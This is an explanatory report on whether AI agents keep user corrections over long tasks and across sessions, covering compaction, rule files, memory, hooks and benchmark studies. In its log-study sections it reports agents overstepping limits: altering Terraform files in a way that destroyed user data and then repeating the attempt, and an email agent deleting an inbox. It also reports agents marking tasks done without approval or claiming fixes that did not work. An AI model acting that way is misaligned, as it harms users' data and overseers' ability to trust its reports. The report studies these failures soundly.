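# Whether AI Agents Keep User Corrections Through Long Tasks and Across Sessions

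## What a correction is and where an agent can keep it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading, calling software tools and observing the results until it finishes a task. Coding agents write and test software, and other agents handle email or operate a web browser. A correction is a message or edit in which a user indicates that the agent did something wrong or should do it differently. Some corrections repair a single output, while a standing correction is meant to govern what the agent does from then on, whether later in the same task or in another task weeks afterwards.

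Users often correct coding agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, grouped the sessions by user behavior. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. This type accounted for 36.7% of sessions even in "vibe coding", where people leave nearly all the code to the agent.

A deployed model generally does not learn from a correction as a person might, because its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that retraining needs costly infrastructure, can damage abilities the model already has, and requires new evaluation and safety testing after every update. An agent that works through a difficult request today therefore has to work it out again if the same request arrives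 tomorrow. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes. For a correction to last, some part of the system other than the weights has to store it and apply it at the right moment.

### From step 40 to the next session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add automatic retries to a payments service. At step 40 the agent writes a line that prints an error message to the terminal. The developer types: "Use the project's logger, not print." (A logger records a program's events in a place the team can search later.)

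The message goes first to the harness, the software that builds the model's input and runs its tools. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the developer can send the message without stopping the run. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the message waits in a queue while tools are running, and the model reads it as soon as they finish, before its next step. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the usual cycle, which then continues. The model receives its general instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, and responds with text, tool requests or both. The harness runs the requested tools, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model responds without requesting a tool.

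*Wink* (2026), a paper on steering coding agents back on course, expresses each step as a draw from a conditional distribution. In simplified form:

next message and action ~ f( · | trajectory so far, new user message)

The trajectory is the full record of user messages, model messages, tool calls and observations. The formula has no separate term for lessons learned. At step 41 the remark about the logger is the newest item in the input, and by step 200 it is one line among file contents and test output. At both steps, the model can act on the remark only because its text is still in the input.

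A correction may not stay in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Everything in the session accumulates there, and one large file can use thousands of tokens, the word fragments used to measure text length. When space runs short, the harness replaces the older part of the context with something shorter, usually a summary that a model writes. This is called compaction. Many systems do it long before the window fills, because accuracy falls as the input grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. After compaction, the agent continues from the summary as if it were the original record. If the summary of the payments work lists the edited files and the failing tests but omits the logger, the agent has no trace of the correction.

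Even without compaction, a correction can fail to reach part of the work, because a harness may hand a subtask to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own context. In Anthropic's design, an ordinary subagent loads the project's instructions but does not receive the main agent's conversation, so it gets the correction about the logger only if the main agent repeats it when assigning the work.

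A session is one continuous run of an agent with a user. A developer who resumes yesterday's session gets its history back, but a new session starts with an empty conversation. Claude Code saves each transcript to disk, including the sentence about the logger, but a new session does not load that file. In Anthropic's walk-through of a typical session, project instructions, saved notes and descriptions of the available tools enter the context before the user types anything. A correction from last week can affect the new session only if it is in that material or the agent can find it by searching.

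### How long a correction should last

"Use the project's logger, not print" leaves its own lifetime open. The developer might mean that line, the payments task or all future work on the project. Four kinds of correction differ in how long they should last:

- A one-off repair fixes one output and then has nothing left to govern: "This line should go to the logger. Change it."
- A rule for the task lasts until the agent finishes it: "Leave the database tables alone while you add the retries." Many rules of this kind are side constraints, instructions that limit how the agent does a task without changing its goal.
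- A rule for the project or the user lasts until someone withdraws it: "In this codebase we always use the logger."
- An updated fact lasts until the fact changes again: "The logger has moved to a new module."

A user who abandons the retries and asks for a refund page is making a new request rather than a correction. *SWE-chat* likewise distinguishes people who correct output while keeping the same goal from those who change the goal midway.

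When a fact changes, the agent must replace the old version as well as store the new one. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a framework in which a user's preferences can change at any time, and the agent must add new preferences and revise outdated ones, such as a favourite drink that has changed. An old entry left in place becomes a stale rule, which is a stored correction or instruction that was right when someone wrote it but no longer is.

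A correction's scope is the set of users, projects, tasks and conditions it applies to, and an agent can apply a correction too narrowly or too broadly. If it forgets a project rule against print statements, they return the next week and the developer has to repeat the correction. If it treats a one-off removal of print statements as a permanent rule, it may later break a command-line script that prints results for another program to read. Chen and colleagues document a case of widened scope. The task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another, but the instruction in the summary written at compaction was to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed.

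An agent that saves every correction tends to forget less but over-apply more, while one that waits for the word "always" tends to over-apply less but forget more. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns conversational corrections into reusable rules. When learning a rule, the system uses the recent conversation to interpret the user's remark, then judges whether the requirement should persist and where it applies. It does not store task-specific instructions, and it leaves feedback inactive if the meaning or scope remains unclear. This caution could leave a bare remark about the logger unlearned.

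Structured feedback leaves the agent much less to guess. In *Jev-DLC* (2026), the user accepts or revokes actions from a finite set of candidates, so each correction translates directly into a preference for one action over another. The method does not yet handle free-form feedback like the developer's correction in the example.

### Six places to keep it

| Place | Who usually puts the correction there | What ends its life there |
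|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user | Compaction, or the start of a new session |
| Summary | A model, during compaction | A later compaction, or a new session |
| Rule file | The user | Someone edits or deletes the line |
| Memory store | The agent | Pruning, merging or overwriting |
| Executable check | A developer | Someone removes or disables it |
| Model weights | Whoever trains the model | Further training, or a switch to another model |

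The conversation holds the user's exact words and the summary paraphrases them, but neither carries over to a new session automatically. A rule file, which is a text file of instructions such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, does carry over because the harness loads it when a session starts. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when users find themselves retyping a correction from the last session. The file's location determines whether it applies to a whole organization, one person's work on every project, or a single project. The logger rule belongs in the project's shared file, where colleagues' agents will load it too.

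Agent memory consists of notes or records that a system keeps outside the context and brings back later. In Claude Code's version, "auto memory", the model takes its own notes from the user's corrections and preferences. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, so a note on line 230 stays on disk but isn't in the context at the start. Other stores depend on search. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, the agent sees a stored lesson only if it chooses to search and the search finds that lesson. A background process also prunes old entries and reconciles conflicting ones. Mistakes in such a store can be awkward to undo because, according to *Always-On Agents*, agents' memory layers don't use the version history that lets people roll back changes to code. A rule file that the team keeps under version control avoids that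 problem.

Rule files and auto memory both add text to the model's input, and Anthropic warns that Claude treats this text as context, not as enforced configuration. An executable check is code that can enforce a correction. One example is a hook, which the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a command, and which can block the action. A hook for the logger rule could inspect each proposed edit and reject any that adds a print call to the payments service. The model would then receive the rejection instead of a result. Hooks run outside the context window, so compaction cannot remove them, but they require a condition that a program can test. A program can easily test "no print calls in this folder", but "explain the important tradeoffs" needs another model to judge.

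No major deployed agent appears to learn an individual user's corrections in its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model during a chat leaves its weights unchanged, which protects against abuse, since bad actors could otherwise train it to be racist. ChatGPT and Claude Code personalize through remembered details and notes, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. Cursor comes closest among widely used products by training its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the training pools responses from many users and needs large batches because the signal is noisy, so a single remark about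 a logger would have little effect. Customer-specific training exists for organizations. The start-up Engram builds this kind of memory, and AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists its Microsoft 365 work as still a pilot.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, trained a small model on the replies of simulated users, including a student who objected whenever homework answers looked AI-written. They counted the sessions until the model's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. Training for each user separately was barely faster than using Mem0, a conventional memory store, averaging 15.0 sessions against 15.1. Training jointly on three users reduced the average to 10.3. Because training stores the corrections in the model's weights, it also adds no text to the context.

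### The chain from correction to behaviour

Wherever the system keeps it, a correction has to pass through several stages before it changes later behaviour:

P(obeyed later) = P(captured) × P(kept | captured) × P(brought back | kept) × P(followed | brought back)

"Captured" means the system has recorded the correction as a standing one, with the right scope. "Kept" means the record survives intact until the correction next applies. "Brought back" means the correction is in the context at that moment, and "followed" means the agent's behaviour conforms to it. Each stage presupposes the one before, so the multiplication holds without assuming that the stages are independent. The first three stages concern retention, which is whether the correction is still present in the summary, memory or context, and the last concerns compliance. Zhou and colleagues stress that an agent can store a correction,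 retrieve it, have it in context and still violate it.

If the four probabilities were, hypothetically, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, their product would be about 0.35. The agent would follow the correction only about one time in three, even though no stage fails more than three times in ten. Perfect compliance at the last stage would raise the product only to about 0.50. Reaching 0.9 would require about 0.97 at every stage.

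The failures also cluster by correction. Capture and keeping often succeed or fail once per correction, while the agent has to bring the correction back and follow it every time it applies. In that case, the same numbers mean that the system loses 28% of corrections outright and the agent follows the rest about half the time. Some developers would find that the agent never follows their rule, and others would see it followed one day and ignored the next.

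Agents sometimes do the right thing without a correction. In a test that Zhou and colleagues built from real coding corrections, agents without any of the user's rules still satisfied 31.6% of the checks. If the imaginary agent did equally well whenever the correction did not reach it, its observed compliance would be about 0.51, but only 0.35 would come from the correction. In the same test, agents with the full set of rules in their context satisfied 55.0% of the checks, so 0.7 for the last stage is not a pessimistic guess.

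Where a correction is stored affects the stage at which it is likely to be lost. A rule file is almost certain to be brought back at the start of a session, but a person usually has to write the correction into it. A searchable memory can capture more corrections without that effort, but searches may miss some of them. A hook makes it nearly certain that a correction is followed, but only for what its code can detect.

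The product measures only forgetting, so an agent could score 1 by applying every correction everywhere, including to the script that is supposed to print. A test for over-application has to put the agent in situations where the correction does not apply and count how often the agent applies it anyway.

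## How often coding and computer-use agents repeat corrected mistakes

Users very often object to coding agents' work, and published logs contain clear cases of an agent repeating a mistake after a user objected to it. How often agents do this is much less certain, because the large studies of real use count objections, broken instructions or sessions with some kind of trouble, but not how many times a user had to give the same correction.

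### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* collects sessions from developers who installed Entire, a tool that logs coding-agent sessions and links them to code changes. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection, users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

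A language model sorted the pushback into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach, for instance by pointing out a data field the agent overlooked. In a rejection, the user undoes or refuses the work. In a failure report, the user tells the agent its output is broken. One user sent a screenshot of a feature that still didn't work after the agent had reported fixing it.

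Some of the 45.7% counted as pushback consists of new requests rather than corrected mistakes, because the classifier's instructions include changes of mind under "correction" (for example, "on second thought, skip the tests"). The classifier also made errors when tested on 100 prompts labelled by human experts. It distinguished pushback from other prompts with 79% accuracy, which fell to 67% when it had to choose the type as well. If it mislabelled pushback and other prompts at the same rate, the true pushback rate would be about 43%, but unequal error rates could put the true rate much further from 45.7%.

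The labels do not separate a first objection from a repeated one, but individual sessions include examples of repetition. In one, the agent kept modifying the wrong animation parameter despite the user's corrections, because it did not check its assumptions before editing. A model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave this one 10. In another session, a user asked for an update to a README file, the document that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the original request word for word.

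The instructions for the success rating list a user repeating the same instruction or correction as a sign of inefficiency, and they allow a session to score between 50 and 69 even if the user had to redirect the agent more than once on the same point. But the model combines repetition with code quality, how the session ended and other factors in a single score, so the 87.5% of sessions that scored at least 50 could include few repeated corrections or many.

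### Broken constraints in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what users objected to in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, the shared folders where developers keep a project's code and its history. *SWE-chat* supplied 5,785 of the sessions, so the two studies are not independent. The rest were chat histories that developers had exported as text files with a tool called SpecStory and published with their code. The sessions include command-line agents such as Claude Code and assistants built into code editors such as Cursor.

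The researchers used GPT-5.4 in three passes. In the first, it read each whole session and recorded episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. It had to support every episode with quotations and turn numbers. A manual check of 100 records found two common kinds of false alarm. The model flagged behaviour that the developer had not minded, or it attributed to the agent failures that depended on files or actions missing from the log. In the second pass, the model therefore checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118 of 29,896. In the third, it labelled the form, cause, damage and resolution of each remaining episode. Two experts reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and rated the extraction's completeness at an average of 1.77 out of 2.

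The most common form was violating a constraint the developer had explicitly stated, which occurred in 38.33% of episodes. The share was higher in command-line sessions (49.49%) than in editor sessions (32.26%), but editor sessions had more episodes overall per user turn (0.132, against 0.051 on the command line). Multiplying these figures gives roughly 4.3 constraint violations per 100 user turns in editors and 2.5 on the command line. These rates are only loosely comparable, because people tend to delegate broader tasks to command-line agents and a single turn can cover much more work.

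The command-line figure of 0.051 episodes per turn is also far below *SWE-chat*'s 45.7% pushback rate. Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence of a departure from the developer's wishes, and one episode can contain several objections. They instructed the model to treat episodes as distinct if they involved different constraints, defects or corrective actions. If an agent broke the same rule three times, the model could therefore record only one episode.

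The annotating model labeled the cause of 73.68% of the constraint violations as "instruction-following failure", a residual category for cases where the agent received a clear instruction and the log shows no more specific reason for the failure. The model attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to "context loss", meaning that the agent's output contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. This low figure does not show that agents rarely forget. The context-loss label covers both agents that no longer had the earlier text and agents that had it but did not use it. The model's cause labels matched the experts' agreed labels in only 72% of cases, and the experts initially agreed with each other in 65%. Most sessions were also too short to test memory hard, with a median of three user messages in Cursor and five in Claude Code.

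Some violations continued after repeated pushback. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them not to, failed to reuse an existing to-do list, and marked tasks as done without the explicit approval the developer required. In one of the most serious cases, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the project's Terraform files, which define its cloud infrastructure, in a way that replaced the store of user accounts. The developer objected angrily that this had destroyed user data. In the next message, the developer reported that the agent's changes would have deleted the store again, and the agent acknowledged that it had just tried the same thing. Only one agent turn separated the two objections, so the length of the conversation can hardly explain the repeated mistake.

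A resolution is visible in only 9.33% of the logged episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in most of the others the developer took over. The 91.49% is not a success rate for all corrections, because the outcome is unknown in about nine episodes in ten. Developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, so silence after a correction could mean that it worked or that the developer gave up.

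Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell. Constraint violations made up a growing share of them, while the share involving faulty code declined. This suggests that agents improved more slowly at following constraints than at avoiding faulty code. Because the total fell, the growing share does not establish that agents broke constraints more often.

### From one session to the next

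Tang and colleagues compared consecutive sessions in the same repository and found that an episode was more likely when the previous session had contained one. The probability that a session contained at least one episode was 0.519 if the previous session did and 0.336 if it did not.

It is tempting to read this as evidence that agents forget overnight what users taught them, but differences between repositories could produce the same numbers. Suppose that half of all repositories are easy and have trouble in 20% of sessions, while the other half are hard and have trouble in 62%. Suppose also that, within each repository, what happens in one session has no effect on the next. Then, with equal numbers of sessions from each half:

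P(trouble next | trouble now) = (0.20² + 0.62²) / (0.20 + 0.62) ≈ 0.518

P(trouble next | no trouble now) = (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.62 × 0.38) / (0.80 + 0.38) ≈ 0.335

These invented repositories reproduce the observed gap almost exactly, although nothing carries over between their sessions. The gap appears because a session with trouble is more likely to come from a hard repository. Demanding users would have the same effect as hard code, because the study detects an episode only when someone objects.

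The researchers also found that when two consecutive sessions both had episodes, each form of trouble was more likely than chance to appear in the second if it had appeared in the first. The effect was strongest for malformed commands, which were 4.1 times as likely as usual after a session that also had them. Some of these are probably true repeats. In one session, the agent chained commands in a way that Windows PowerShell did not accept, and a new session on the same computer could easily begin with the same error. For constraint violations, a match is weaker evidence of a repeated mistake, because ignoring a ban on new files one day and a request for approval the next counts as the same form.

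*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at repetition within a session. It classifies 74,998 messages from 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions, also collected through SpecStory. In 7.21% of messages, developers redirected an agent whose output ran but didn't do what they intended. One developer asked, "Why aren't you following @user-preferences.mdc right now?", referring to a file of stored preferences. In 3.76% of messages, developers reported that an earlier fix had failed.

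Reports of failed fixes clustered within sessions. After one such report, the next message in the session was 5.19 times as likely as usual to be another. From the last message of one session to the first message of the next, the ratio was only 1.19. Starting a new session may have helped, but developers also write differently in opening messages. Redirections made up 0.73% of opening messages and 8.40% of later ones. A developer who hits the same bug the next day may describe it as a new problem, and the classifier would then be unlikely to label the message as a repeat.

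### Closer measures of recurrence

*Wink*, a paper from Meta, measured how agents in production responded to corrections from software rather than from users. A classifier found failures to follow instructions, a category that includes not acting on user feedback, in 15.95% of about 42,800 trajectories. In a separate live experiment, a monitoring model checked agents at fixed intervals and inserted written guidance when it detected misbehaviour. Another model then read the next 15 steps and counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the work was moving forward.

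Agents recovered in 90.93% of the trajectories with one intervention and in 79.07% of those with several. For departures from the user's request, the rates were 87.83% and 78.52%. In a sample of failed recoveries that the researchers read themselves, the agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of cases. Others failed for reasons other than a repeated mistake, such as the agent stopping too early or its tools breaking. If that sample was representative, agents ignored the guidance in about 6% of all trajectories with guidance. This is fairly encouraging for the moments just after a correction, but the 15-step window doesn't cover what happens 200 steps later or in the next session.

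*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) directly counts repeated errors across sessions, but on a very small scale. In one deployment, nine kinds of coding error each led to a written rule, and none recurred afterwards. The paper counts 74 "session-exposures", one for each rule in each session after it was written, but all 74 come from the same ten sessions. For any one of the oldest rules, which were in place for all ten, zero recurrences is statistically compatible with a true recurrence rate as high as 26% per session. There was also no comparison group without the rules, so some of the errors might not have recurred anyway.

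Other data show that agents repeat corrected mistakes, but not how often. Zhou and colleagues built their test from one user's past corrections and kept only preferences that reflected recurring friction, so their sample can't be used to estimate a rate. *SWE-chat* could be used to estimate one, because 78% of its 589 users contributed more than one session. That would require matching each correction with the later situations in which it applied, including those where the agent complied and the user had no reason to write anything.

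### Agents outside coding

All of these logs come from coding tools. There is much less evidence on agents that operate a browser, manage a desktop or act as personal assistants, and most of it comes from benchmarks and single incidents, such as an email agent that deleted a user's inbox.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) covers 185 benchmark tasks that an agent had previously got wrong, including some from beyond coding. Of these, 101 came from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, 44 from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 40 from Claw-Eval, which also extends beyond coding. The agent attempted each task three more times. Without a stored lesson, it succeeded all three times on 9.7% of tasks. When it first repaired the mistake and saved a lesson for itself, the figure rose to 18.9%.

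Even with a stored lesson, the agent failed at least once on about four in five of these tasks. However, this result is about self-correction, since no user told the agent what to do differently. The selection also favored tasks that were hard for this agent, and it could fail the same task twice by making different mistakes. Following a preference such as "ask before sending an email" may be far easier than answering a difficult research question, so the figures do not apply directly to personal assistants.

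### What the logs leave out

The public logs come from people who chose to record and publish their sessions, and they include no private company code. About 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from the repository of Entire, the company whose tool collects the data. The collections are also tiny compared with actual use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, draws on a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 alone, more than 700 times as many as *SWE-chat* contains. However, it analyzes computing workload, so it doesn't show how often agents repeat corrected mistakes.

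*SWE-chat* is probably also missing some of the worst sessions. Entire publishes a session's log along with the code it produced, so *SWE-chat* leaves out sessions where the user abandoned all of the agent's output. These likely include sessions where the user gave up after making the same correction three times.

Other users stop correcting the agent and fix its work themselves. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) studied 4,550 sets of code changes that agents proposed in 81 open-source repositories. Humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging code, mostly in follow-up edits without raising the issue in review. A developer who replaces a print statement with a call to the project's logger without telling the agent leaves no correction in the transcript for it to remember. If the agent uses a print statement again the next day, a study of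 the transcripts will either miss the mistake or count it as a first mistake.

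## Corrections that stay in the context and are still ignored

The logs of real sessions did not show whether an agent had lost a correction or ignored one still in context. Experiments can show this, because the researcher can keep the text in the model's input. They have found that models often break rules that are still in context, and that a chat model can usually restate the rule it breaks.

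Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, wrote conversations in which a user sets a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks questions that invite longer answers. At five points between turn 3 and turn 12, they split the conversation into two copies. In one they asked the next question, and in the other they asked the model to restate the rule. Across seven models, in 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the rule in the first copy, it restated the rule correctly in the second. A developer who asks an agent to restate the rule about the logger, and gets the right answer, therefore learns little about whether the agent will follow it.

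Failures were fairly rare, and most models' success rates barely fell over the conversation. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time and accounted for more than half of all failures. The chats also didn't involve tools, whereas a coding agent can accumulate hundreds of tool results after a correction.

### Four possible causes

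One possible cause is distance. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* showed that models answered questions about a set of documents better when the relevant text was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. On NVIDIA's later RULER benchmark, only about half of the models advertised for 32,000 tokens or more performed satisfactorily on long inputs. But in such tests, the question points to the text the model needs. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) notes that a standing instruction has no such cue. For example, when an agent is asked to write error handling for the payments service, the task may not mention the logger.

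A model may also ignore a correction because of newer material in the context or its own default habits. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested both on 12 models in a scripted debugging session with simulated tools. Early in the session, each model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every answer, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The user later asked for a detailed incident report, at a turn that varied from 5 to 25.

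Mistral Large 3 always included the required incident number, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Three of the four models with data for each rule showed this difference between requirements and prohibitions. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.

Habit is a plausible explanation, since models tend to use bullet points in reports and have to suppress that tendency every time to follow the ban. An agent told to "use the project's logger, not print" may have the same difficulty. Another possible explanation is that each answer with the incident number adds an example of compliance to the context, while an answer without bullet points contains no visible reminder of the ban. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

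To separate the effect of competing material from that of length, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-management tools (about 10,000 tokens) to some sessions and slightly longer, neutral tool descriptions to others. In the two models tested with both, the cloud tools raised the failure rate by 12.7 and 7.3 percentage points, and the neutral text produced at most 38% of that increase. This suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its length. But the effect was modest, both models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) are old, and neither was among those that showed the sharp decline on prohibitions.

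The agent may also imitate its own earlier mistakes. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, in which models' accuracy per step fell as the run went on, even though they were given the plan and the necessary knowledge in advance. That study attributed the decline to "self-conditioning", in which a model's past errors make further errors more likely. It did not test user corrections to coding agents, and none of the agent experiments here isolates this cause.

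Other people's code could have the same effect. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules in agents' instruction files about which parts of a program may import which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and it kept breaking nearly all of those 33. An agent that reads such a rule and then opens the code gets contradictory guidance. The study did not measure whether agents follow such rules less often.

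### McMillan's experiment with instruction files

McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to find out which features of an instruction file affect compliance. The target rule required the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions. Without the rule, agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so compliance in the other sessions can be attributed to the rule.

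The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one web project, with 50 sessions per condition spread evenly over five coding tasks. It varied four features of the instruction files:

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| File length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
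| Number of instruction files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The evidence that the effect is negligible is weaker for position and number of files, where the experiment could have missed differences of up to about six percentage points.

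The result for contradiction is surprising, because the second file included an instruction not to put such comments inside functions. But both instructions were there from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new request conflicts with a correction from an hour earlier.

Compliance did fall within sessions. Each additional function the agent wrote was associated with 5.6% lower odds of following the rule. At that average rate, an agent that began at 80% compliance would fall to about 69% after ten more functions. The median session had only 14 turns, so the decline did not require an especially long session.

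The decline depended heavily on the task, and also on the type of code the agent was writing. There was no overall downward trend when the agent added a login system, but the odds of compliance fell by about 17% with each function when it built an analytics dashboard. In the dashboard's component files, compliance fell from 98% for the first three functions to 66% for functions 4 to 15 and 14% for functions 16 to 23. Compliance stayed high in page and layout files.

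Overall compliance also differed by task, from 84.4% for adding a button to 45.1% for reorganizing an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code. Agents might have followed the example of existing functions that lacked the comment, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to establish this.

In 65.7% of the main sessions, the agent left the comment out at least once, and the first omission was typically at the fourth function. After that omission, the agent still followed the rule in 55.0% of functions, so it had not lost the rule completely. Compliance was only slightly higher when the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, at 72.0% of functions compared with 62.8% otherwise.

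Compliance also varied by model. With the same instruction file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that turned on adaptive thinking by default, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone.

McMillan noticed the decline within sessions during the analysis and had not set out to test it, so the finding needs replication. The rule was also given in advance, whereas users type corrections after seeing a mistake. A correction might have more influence than the rule did, or it might lose influence in the same way.

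### Requirements that must keep holding

Three benchmarks from May and June 2026 test whether agents can keep meeting earlier requirements while a user adds and changes others. They score the finished software, so their results don't separate forgotten requirements from ordinary bugs.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 programming tasks with 227 rounds of instructions in total. In one data-processing task, a later round replaces the checksum method, while most earlier behaviour has to stay the same. After each round, tests check every requirement still in force, and a single failure ends the attempt. The persistent score is the average share of rounds an agent passed in at least one of four attempts. For the single-round score, the agent attempts each round once, starting from a correct reference version of all earlier work.

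| Model | Persistent score | Single-round score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6% | 56.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 29.4% | 57.3% | 15.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17.3% | 7.9% | 11.5% |
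| Gemini 3.1 | 13.7% | 46.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.4% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.7% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Doubao 2.0 | 1.9% | 23.8% | 0.0% |

The average pass rate in persistent sessions fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. Much of this fall occurs because an attempt ends at its first failure, so the fall alone is not evidence of rapid forgetting. Attempts that had not yet failed had about a 76% chance of passing each further round between rounds 1 and 3, 89% between rounds 3 and 5, and 82% between rounds 5 and 10. The last figure is rough because not every task has ten rounds. The risk of failure did not clearly grow with each round, but weaker agents drop out early, which could hide a growing risk among those that remain.

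Agents were worse at changing earlier behaviour than at adding features. They passed 43.2% of early rounds that added a feature, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that overturned a core assumption.

Between 87% and 90% of failures were labelled "missed active requirement", which covers both new requests the agent never fulfilled and old ones it neglected, so the labels don't show how many failures came from forgetting. Separate labels cover regressions, where a later edit breaks something that worked, and stale behaviour, where the program still follows a request the user has since replaced. Regressions were more prominent among the strongest agents and stale behaviour among the middle group. Weaker agents often failed before reaching the rounds where either could happen.

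StaminaBench tests agents on a single web server program for up to 100 turns, each requesting five changes. Without test feedback, GLM-5 lasted longest, passing an average of 6.2 turns with its best harness. The other models' best averages were 3.8 for Kimi K2.5, 3.2 for Qwen3.5-122B, 1.4 for Devstral 2, 0.9 for both Devstral Small 2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 0.3 for Nemotron Super.

In many of the failures, agents broke explicit instructions. A common mistake was accepting an empty value in a field where the instructions prohibited one. Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents pay less attention to instructions as the context grows. That may explain some later failures, but several models failed almost immediately, before much text could have accumulated. The agent could also reread the instructions in a file, but they may not have still been in its context.

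Telling the agent exactly what it had got wrong helped greatly. GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns in the OpenCode harness with up to two retries per turn and detailed test results, but 10.7 when it learned only that some test had failed. Detailed results remind the agent of a neglected instruction, but they also help it find ordinary bugs, so the gain doesn't measure how much the agent had forgotten.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting forgotten requirements. It converts 75 coding tasks into conversations with a simulated user, who begins with a vague request, inspects the work and reveals the requirements one at a time. It grades the result with the same tests it uses when the agent gets the full specification at the start.

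| Model | Solved with full specification | Solved through conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

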